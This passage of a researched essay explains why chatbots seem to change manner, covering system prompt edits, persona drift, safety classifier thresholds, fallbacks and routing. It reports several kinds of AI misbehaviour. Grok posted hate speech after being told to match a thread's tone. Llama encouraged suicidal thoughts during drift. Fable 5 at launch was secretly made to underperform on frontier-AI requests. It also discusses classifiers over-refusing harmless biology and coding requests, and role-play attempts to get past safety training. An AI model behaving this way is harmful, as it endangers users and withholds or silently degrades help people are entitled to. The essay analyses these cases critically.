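Willison also found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending abusive conversations that weren't in the published prompt. When asked where the rules came from, the model replied that the app adds text for memory, past chats and various tools after the core prompt. Models can invent descriptions of their hidden context, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it publishes only part of the text. A change in the published prompt is therefore good evidence that the instructions changed,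 but an unchanged prompt is much weaker evidence that they stayed the same.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI traced the most drastic documented change in a chatbot's manner to a few lines of instructions. Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, so its failures were easy to see.

The first of the two incidents changed what Grok talked about more than its tone. On 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter reviews, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication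 of the prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

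To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the system to see what each one did, a method called ablation, and identified three instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third asked for engaging, humanlike replies. According to xAI, the instruction to match the tone was particularly harmful because it led Grok to go along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

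Two kinds of hidden context, an instruction and the thread it applies to, can combine. An instruction to match a thread's tone does little harm in a gardening thread but makes extremist replies more likely when the thread contains extremist posts. Someone who tested the instruction only on friendly posts might never notice the danger.

xAI's account is plausible, because the trouble began within hours of the update and stopped being a mystery once the company tested individual lines. But xAI didn't publish the results of those tests, and there was at least one other candidate. Over the 4 July weekend, the company had updated Grok's public instructions so that the bot would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably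 played a role too.

xAI also stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That may be true of what changed on 7 July, but it can't fully explain what Grok wrote. A prompt works only through the weights, and a model with stronger trained resistance might not have written such posts under the same three lines.

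### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, people complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes in the product. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, but not the API.

| Dates | Change | Models affected | Effect |
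|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Felt less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetful, repetitive, odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A length limit in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

The first change was to a setting, not hidden text. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high effort, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most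 people kept the medium default, and on 7 April the company reversed its decision. The default became "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and high for every other model.

So the company had announced the first change, and users could undo it themselves, yet many still experienced it as a decline in Claude.

The second change was a bug in how Claude Code handled old reasoning. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer back to its reasons for earlier file edits and tool use. To make long sessions cheaper and faster, Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a cache. It clears the cache when a session goes idle, so a user who comes back later has to wait while the system processes everything again. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to leave less text to reprocess by deleting old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour.

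Instead, the program kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning for the current task. Claude continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

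The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

The third change is the most relevant to personality, because it was an instruction about how to write. Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with the new model on 16 April. It then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

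That figure only weakly supports Anthropic's diagnosis. The company doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error, and if it ran enough evaluations, one could have shown a drop by chance, though the drop on two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says the line was harmful in combination with other changes to the prompt, so 3 percent may not be the effect of the line alone.

### Why it looked like one broad decline

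The three changes affected different people at different times. From 4 to 25 March, only the lower effort was active. From 26 March some users also had the bug, and between 7 and 10 April they had only the bug. For most of the following week none of the three was active, at least for people who had installed the corrected version, and then the length limit took effect.

Suppose three programmers write on the same forum that Claude has got worse, each because of a different problem. The first keeps the default effort and gets hasty answers in March. The second always chooses high effort but leaves sessions open over lunch, and in early April finds that Claude has forgotten the morning's decisions. The third tries Opus 4.7 on 17 April and thinks its work is sloppy. To someone reading the forum, these problems seem like one decline lasting six weeks.

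This kind of problem is also hard to see in averages. Suppose one session in five sits idle for an hour, and the bug doubles the failure rate in those sessions from 10 to 20 percent. The overall rate rises only from 10 to 12 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20), which is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad week. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March and at first couldn't tell them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. Much the same happened in August 2025, when three infrastructure faults overlapped.

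Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching first toward editing first, with less reasoning. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but her findings fit the three causes. Records like hers can show that behaviour changed, but it would have been hard to tell from them whether the cause was a lower effort setting or deleted reasoning, since both leave the model with less thinking to work from.

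Another user reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and built a workaround that improved the results. InfoQ treats the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it's weak support because the workaround countered five bad habits at once.

Commenters also objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older one, and asked the company to tell users about such edits. Notice would have helped most in mid-April, when Anthropic released the new prompt and Opus 4.7 on the same day, so anyone who tried the new model that week was judging a verbose model with instructions to be terse.

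People mainly complained that Claude Code was forgetful, repetitive or less intelligent, and seldom seem to have called it unfriendly. A 25-word limit could make a coding assistant seem curt, but Anthropic checked whether the limit hurt the assistant's coding and published nothing about its warmth.

### The long-conversation reminder

In 2025, some Claude users complained that the chatbot still worked but turned cold partway through a chat. They blamed a block of text called the long-conversation reminder.

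Anthropic acknowledges the reminder in its published prompts. Its prompt for Opus 4.7 lists six kinds of reminder that the company may send when a classifier has flagged the user's message or "some other condition has been met". Anthropic attaches the one for long conversations to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions.

Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, quotes the reminder text that appeared in Claude's visible thinking. It instructed Claude never to open by calling an idea good, great or fascinating, and to evaluate theories critically instead of praising them. It also instructed Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality and to avoid reinforcing such beliefs. Fitzgerald describes a collaborator that became distant and suspicious once the reminders appeared, and quotes a user whose long conversations all ended up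 being about them.

The complaint has a plausible mechanism. If an instruction to stop complimenting people arrives after two hours of friendly work, the next reply should sound colder. Someone who had shared an ambitious theory might suddenly get a list of its flaws and a question about how they were sleeping.

Fitzgerald's article is weak evidence, though. It is an angry opinion piece that doesn't count affected conversations or compare replies with and without the reminder. Fitzgerald claims that Anthropic treats long conversations as inherently suspicious, but the quoted lines don't mention length. Users who could read the instruction may also have become more likely to interpret ordinary disagreement as suspicion.

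Text of this kind had a decent reason behind it, since a chatbot that praises everything can encourage a user's delusions, and the harm may build up over a long chat. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.5 contains a very similar passage about mental health, and usefully adds that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality. Anthropic seems to have wanted Claude to be as cautious at the end of a conversation as at the start, but a user experiences the reminder as a sudden change.

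Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to make such safeguards invisible. Hiding the text wouldn't make Claude any warmer, and users would have no way of knowing why it had become colder.

### Drift within one conversation

A chatbot's manner can also change during a chat even when the company adds nothing to the context. The model rereads the conversation each time it answers, so the user's messages and its own earlier replies help shape the next reply. Researchers call this kind of gradual change persona drift.

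Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations. Then they calculated a direction that separates the model's normal manner from the roles:

v = mean(h | default assistant) − mean(h | playing a role)

This is the same kind of subtraction that produces a persona vector. The further a reply's activations lie along v, the more the model is behaving as it usually does as an assistant.

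Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their default when helping with coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Where a model's reply fell on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, so drift was not simply a result of the conversation getting longer. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. If a chat moves from a spreadsheet to loneliness, the new subject may change the chatbot's manner.

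Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit the drift. At selected points in the network, they applied the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the rule adds 2 to a position of 3 and leaves positions above 5 unchanged. The rule cut harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on four tests of ability.

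Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether a model keeps up an unusual manner that its system prompt specifies. They wrote one prompt for a sarcastic adviser and another for a cold, machinelike one, and also ran each model without either. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages under all three conditions, producing 90,000 replies in total. Another language model, calibrated against five human raters, scored the replies on scales from 1 to 7.

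| Model | Sarcastic prompt: early effect on inappropriateness | Change over 100 turns | Cold prompt: early effect on empathy | Change over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.37 | −2.91 | −2.89 | +0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.50 | −3.00 | −2.61 | +0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.55 | −0.15 | −3.23 | +0.48 |

The early effect is the average difference from the model's default over the first 33 turns. All three models followed their instructions at first. DeepSeek and GPT then lost most of their sarcasm, while Gemini stayed almost as sarcastic. The cold personas grew a little warmer in every model but stayed much colder than the default. Both changes were larger in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in conversations about entertainment.

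The default replies seem to have changed too. Averaged over empathy and humanlike manner, the gap between the cold and default replies shrank by more than the cold replies rose. This implies that the default replies fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, perhaps because the scripts became more practical as they went on. A user might describe this as the chatbot slowly becoming colder, even though nobody had changed the system.

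Reani and colleagues tested older models with scripted users who couldn't react to the models' replies. They also kept only a sliding window of recent conversation in the models' context, so the amount of drift might differ at a company that manages long chats differently.

The starting manner did not last the whole conversation in either study. Lu and colleagues saw models start at their default and leave it when users drew them away, while Reani and colleagues saw personas start far from the default and return to it. The results appear to disagree because the two studies had different starting conditions.

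In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of real work, mostly coding, and asked models questions at various points in copies of those sessions. They also compared 23 models on one session. In a typical change, a model that would normally deny having preferences named Python as its favourite programming language. The shift was present at the earliest point they measured and didn't grow afterwards. Compaction, in which a tool replaces a long history with a summary, didn't reliably undo it.

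A short inserted exchange of about 78 tokens made the model more reserved late in a session. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without tastes or feelings about the user, and showed it the format of a proper answer. That so little text had this effect makes it more plausible that Anthropic's much longer reminder made Claude seem cold. The size of the drift is uncertain, because different judge models disagreed even about its direction across the whole collection. The comparisons between models are more consistent.

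### How a long chat or a new memory can pass for an update

Drift and updates are easy to confuse because the user notices both as a reply that sounds wrong. An update to the weights or the system prompt also affects new conversations, while drift and inserted reminders affect only the current one. If drift or a reminder caused the change, sending the same message in a new chat will usually bring the old manner back.

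A change in a person's habits can blur even this distinction. Someone who used to ask quick questions may start writing a novel with the chatbot and keep the same chat open for weeks. More of their messages then come late in a conversation, where reminders and drift affect the replies. Over a month, the chatbot will seem to have changed because the chats have become longer.

Memory is harder to spot because it carries over into new chats. For example, a user filling out a tax form in March might write, "Skip the sympathy and tell me what to do," and the app saves a note that they prefer blunt answers. In April their dog dies. They mention it in a new chat, and the chatbot offers no sympathy and tells them to postpone whatever isn't urgent. If the company released a new model that week, the user will probably blame the model. They could find the cause by turning memory off or deleting the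 note, then asking again.

An update can also change how much a model drifts over a long session. In tests added in September 2026, Ding and colleagues found that Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 3 after long sessions, while GPT-6 hardly shifted. A company could release a model that sounds like its predecessor in a new chat but quite different after three hours of work, and comparing only their opening replies would not reveal the change.

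## Safety classifiers and their thresholds

Anthropic inserts some of its reminders only after a safety classifier flags the user's message. A flag can also have larger effects, such as stopping a reply halfway or moving the rest of the conversation to another model. The company can make flags more or less common overnight without changing the model's weights.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

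A safety classifier's score s, often between 0 and 1, estimates how likely a text is to fall into a category that the company wants to restrict. The classifier flags the text if

s ≥ θ

where θ is the threshold. Suppose someone asks how much chocolate can kill a dog, and a classifier for questions about poisons gives the message a score of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the model answers as usual. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.3, the same message triggers a flag.

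A false positive is a flag on a harmless message, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless messages that are flagged. A false negative is a harmful message that the classifier misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. To reduce both, the company needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

Harmful messages are rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. Take a million messages, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful messages and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At a lower threshold, it catches 99 percent and has a false-positive rate of 3 percent. (These rates are invented.)

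| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged, out of 1,000 | 950 | 990 |
| Harmless messages flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Share of flags that are on harmless messages | 91% | 97% |

If b is the share of messages that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags on harmless messages = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + c·b]

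At a 95 percent catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.1 percent for half the flags to be correct.

The 91 percent refers only to flagged messages, and 99 percent of harmless messages still get through at that threshold. Lowering the threshold catches 40 more harmful messages and flags 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each extra catch. That trade-off might be good if one of the 40 could help someone build a biological weapon, and terrible if the worst they could produce is an offensive poem.

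Even a low false-positive rate adds up over a conversation. At 0.2 percent per message, a harmless conversation of 25 messages has about a 5 percent chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.998²⁵). This assumes that errors are independent between messages, which isn't realistic because they depend on the topic. A biology student may see several wrong flags in an afternoon, while someone who chats about recipes may never see one.

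### What a flag can trigger

A company can run more than one classifier on the same message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether to block the conversation. If the probe flagged 5 percent of harmless messages and the second stage cleared nine in ten of those, the system would wrongly block only 0.5 percent of harmless messages, and the slower model would read only about a twentieth of the traffic.

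Besides a refusal or a fallback, a flag can trigger a warning to the user or an inserted reminder to the model. It can also alter the reply by changing how the model runs for that request.

A researcher who only counted refusals would miss a fallback, because the user still gets an answer.

### How classifiers differ from trained caution

Caution trained into a model's weights can spread to other subjects, but when a classifier doesn't flag a message, the model answers as it would have without the classifier.

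Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners, and offers Fable 5 to everyone with additional classifiers. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions where no fallback occurs. But a security engineer with access to both could find Mythos 5 helpful and Fable 5 evasive about the same code.

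Classifiers can also change much faster than weights. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch triggered a downgrade to another model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. This is one question from one user, but an adjusted filter is a far more likely explanation than a new model trained within days.

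Developers who use the API can often tell the two kinds of refusal apart. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), both come back with the same "refusal" status, but a classifier block normally also names a category, such as cybersecurity or biology.

### Fable 5's wide safety margin

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train a competing model). Requests flagged in any of these areas went to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model.

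Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers trigger on requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request passes only if it looks very clearly safe, so harmful requests are less likely to slip through. The margin also limits the damage when someone finds a way around the classifier, because many workarounds let through only requests within the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

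Anthropic launched Mythos 5 with strict safeguards mainly because of what the model could do and how soon the company wanted to release it. The model was, by Anthropic's account, better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and it might also give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so it blocked almost all biology at first and let people use the model for everything else. It admitted at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

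That argument is reasonable for people who wanted to write software, but it did little for biologists, who got the older model for most of their work.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5 percent of sessions. This figure counts correct and mistaken flags together, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and a session can contain many messages, so it isn't a rate per message either. Most regular users could still see a fallback eventually. If the rate were exactly 5 percent and sessions were independent, someone with 20 sessions would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

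Individual subjects can also differ greatly from the average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line tasks, Anthropic reports that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, between Opus 4.8's 82.7 and Mythos 5's 88. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software problems, Fable 5 scored 95 percent and Mythos 5 95.5, so the classifiers can hardly have affected Fable 5's score.

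*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the new model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The filter soon became stricter for programmers. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers who returned in July were therefore interrupted more often, although the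 model's name was the same and Anthropic describes changes only to the safeguards.

### A different voice in the same conversation

Anthropic's own apps show a notice when a fallback switches the model, and they label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. The original request is still in the conversation at that point and may trigger another fallback. If automatic switching is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

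Suppose a Fable 5 user in June 2026 tells the chatbot that their dog has died, and Fable replies with sympathy. The user then asks whether the chocolate missing from the kitchen could have killed it. The chemistry classifier flags the question, and Opus 4.8 answers it. When the user writes "I should have put it away," Opus answers that too, though it isn't about chemistry. The user might remember only that Claude was kind at first and then became clinical, or the other way round.

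A fallback from Fable to Opus could make some conversations warmer. In pre-launch trials of about 40,000 conversations per model, Anthropic found that Fable's expressed emotion in the Claude app was somewhat more neutral than that of the company's current models. Anthropic hasn't published a direct comparison of the two models' tone after a fallback, but some difference in manner is likely because the fallback model has different weights and may also run with a different system prompt.

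Users read much more of the fallback model's writing if a conversation stays on that model after a flag. In the earlier example, where 0.2 percent of messages are wrongly flagged, the fallback model would write only 0.2 percent of replies if each fallback lasted for one message. If each flag instead moved the rest of a 25-message conversation to the fallback model, it would write about 2.6 percent of replies, 13 times as many.

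A single refusal can change how a chatbot feels to a user. In the discussion around *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), one user had been impressed by Fable's work on a large programming project, then found it "very jarring" and even slightly offensive to have a question rejected. The reaction surprised the user.

People who use Claude through another company's product may not be notified of a fallback. Fallback is off by default in the API, so the developer has to switch it on and decide what to show. Bricken and colleagues warn that after one fallback, later messages can go straight to the second model without any marker in the text of the reply. The usage record still lists the model that answered, but users won't see it unless the developer displays it. In Claude Code, one session can use both models at once, because if the main program has started several subagents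 (helper processes that each work on part of a task), only the flagged one moves to Opus.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that worked without a notice or a fallback. It applied to requests about developing frontier (the most capable) language models, including work on training infrastructure and AI chip design. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), it would limit Claude's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

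Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. A steering vector shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction, as adding a persona vector does. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional or selected weights, which the company can apply for certain requests. A flag could therefore change the hidden context, the activations or the weights used for one request, and the user would see only a weaker answer under the usual model name.

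Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Those organisations could still see many altered replies. If 0.1 percent of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and sent an average number of requests, about 30 percent of their requests would be affected. AI laboratories probably send far more than the average, which would make the share smaller. Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's estimate.

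Anthropic designed one safeguard to weaken the model's ability to do frontier model development and expected it to have "minimal behavioral impact" otherwise, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic reports that, in testing, early prototypes also caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls "apparent distress" in the model, though the version it launched didn't increase that distress.

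Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build similarly dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the rule. It chose a hidden method because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes longer to build. A hidden one could target a narrower set of requests and ship quickly with very few false positives.

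Researchers objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. His main complaint was that the company was misleading its users, and he asked why it hadn't built a classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests as well. He could no longer trust the model for his own work. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

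Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else, so development would continue and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about the effect on scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that silent degradation plausibly broke that commitment from outside the model. It concludes that companies should take guarantees about what happens while a model runs as seriously as their specifications for training it. This seems right, because a promise about a model's character means little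 to users if another layer can override it without their knowledge.

Anthropic reversed the decision late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It said it would make the safeguard visible that week by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. In the statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It revised the system card on 11 June to describe the new safeguard.

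The basic weakness in the argument for secrecy was that people wrongly affected by a hidden safeguard can't notice or report the error, even though such a safeguard may produce fewer false positives. A researcher testing Fable 5 might have published a poor result without knowing that a classifier had caused it. Anyone who got a bad answer about AI training would also have had reason to suspect interference, though that suspicion would usually have been wrong.

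Anthropic warned Goldman that, with the reversal, users might experience more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Howard's objection still applied, since the restriction remained. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, argued that academics and people at non-profits should get access without the safeguards. He accepted only one reason for refusing them that access, a company's need to know who its customers are.

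### The biology classifier after August

Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in its own apps on 6 August. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to spell out the permitted harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic said users should see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms or lab results, or study biology.

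If the new classifier still catches nearly everything dangerous, as Anthropic says it verified, most of the earlier biology fallbacks came from requests that the company now considers acceptable. This fits the base-rate calculation. If retraining removed 85 percent of the false positives at the first threshold there and missed no additional harmful messages, 61 percent of the remaining flags would still be on harmless messages.

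Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the update. Raising the threshold alone could cut fallbacks by 85 percent, so the drop doesn't show whether the classifier became more accurate or more lenient. The description of the retraining makes greater accuracy plausible, but that description comes from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic also uses "false positive" more narrowly than a biologist might. It counts a flag as false only if the content falls outside what the classifier is meant to catch. The classifier is meant to catch dual-use work, which could serve either medicine or weapons and includes much of virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic may therefore count a flag as correct even when the classifier stops an honest vaccine researcher.

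Before the update, a question about a blood test might have switched the rest of the conversation to another model. Afterwards, Fable would usually answer the same question itself. A user might have concluded that Fable had become more relaxed about health, even if its weights hadn't changed.

Cybersecurity classifiers seem to have improved less. In September 2026 Anthropic said its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development, but still told users to expect high fallback rates for routine security tasks. It released Fable 5.1 that month, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the model's safety interventions as adjusted. Any change in the model's manner could therefore come from these adjustments as well as from the new weights and system prompt.

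### Fallback in Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic used the same mechanism in later models, with different coverage for each:

| Model chosen by the user | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model | an Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | no fallback | blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | blocked |

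Opus 5 falls back less often on biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity, but gives no rate.

The fallback model has changed too. Flagged biology questions to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by August, so someone who asked the same question and was flagged both times could have gotten answers that sounded different.

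The same model could also answer the same message in different tones for different accounts. Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" when it refines these safeguards, and it gives verified security and life-science organisations access with fewer restrictions.

A newer model can also bring back a restriction that its predecessor didn't have. Someone who discusses virology with Opus 5 may trigger a fallback after upgrading to Opus 5.5, and Opus 5 will then write the reply.

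## Routing between model variants

Claude's apps switch models when a classifier flags a message, and then stay with the second model. ChatGPT's router has at times chosen a model separately for each message.

### What a router goes by

A router picks a model from a list based on the user's message and any other information the developer gives it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names four inputs for the router launched in August 2025: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The router chose between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Once a user reached a usage limit, mini versions of the two took over.

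Emotional content and the user's plan can also affect routing. A company could also route by load, sending more messages to a cheap model when its servers are busy. OpenAI doesn't list load as a factor, although capacity does affect which models it offers. In August 2025 it restricted GPT-4.5 to its most expensive plan "due to GPUs", the chips that run the models.

Another possible input is the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), users the company identifies as under 18 get a version of ChatGPT with more protections, such as less graphic content and less romantic roleplay. If the company isn't confident about someone's age, it assumes they are under 18. In January 2026 it began estimating age from signals such as the times of day when an account is active. An adult it mistakes for a minor could find ChatGPT prim in every conversation until they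 verify their age. OpenAI doesn't say whether these accounts get a different model.

OpenAI said it trained the GPT-5 router continuously on usage data, including when people switched models by hand, which replies they preferred and how often answers were correct. The router could therefore change from week to week without a release. If people prefer flattering replies, training on their preferences may also teach the router to choose the more flattering model, much as thumbs-up ratings can teach a model to flatter. OpenAI hasn't reported this effect.

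### Difficulty, cost and safety

Routing for difficulty sends a hard maths problem to a reasoning model. Routing for cost sends a heavy user to a mini model. Routing for safety depends on what a message might reveal about the person who wrote it, so "I don't see the point any more" may go to a slow, careful model although it is a short and simple sentence. (Anthropic's misrouted requests of 2025 were a different matter, since they reached the wrong servers by accident.)

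A change to a model affects everyone whose messages reach it, whatever they write about, but users can easily mistake such a change for routing. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings. It also unintentionally shortened the thinking time at a third setting, Extended, and restored it on 4 February. Extended users who began getting hastier answers were still talking to the same model, which was thinking for less time, but they might well have suspected a secret switch to a cheaper one.

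### Why the average hides a change in routing

Take again a model A that gives a warm reply 80 percent of the time and a model B that does so 30 percent of the time. If B answers a share s of all messages, the share of warm replies is

W = 0.8 · (1 − s) + 0.3 · s = 0.8 − 0.5 · s

Each percentage point of traffic that moves to variant B lowers the average by half a point. If B's share rises from 2 to 12 percent, the average falls only from 79 to 74 percent, even though B answers six times as many messages.

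But routers don't assign messages at random. Suppose all of B's extra traffic is emotional messages, and 60 percent of emotional messages now go to B. Emotional messages then get a warm reply 50 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3), down from 79 percent, while the rate for all other messages stays at 79 percent.

For these numbers to fit together, about 17 percent of all messages would have to be emotional. If emotional messages are rarer, the same change is even harder to see in the average:

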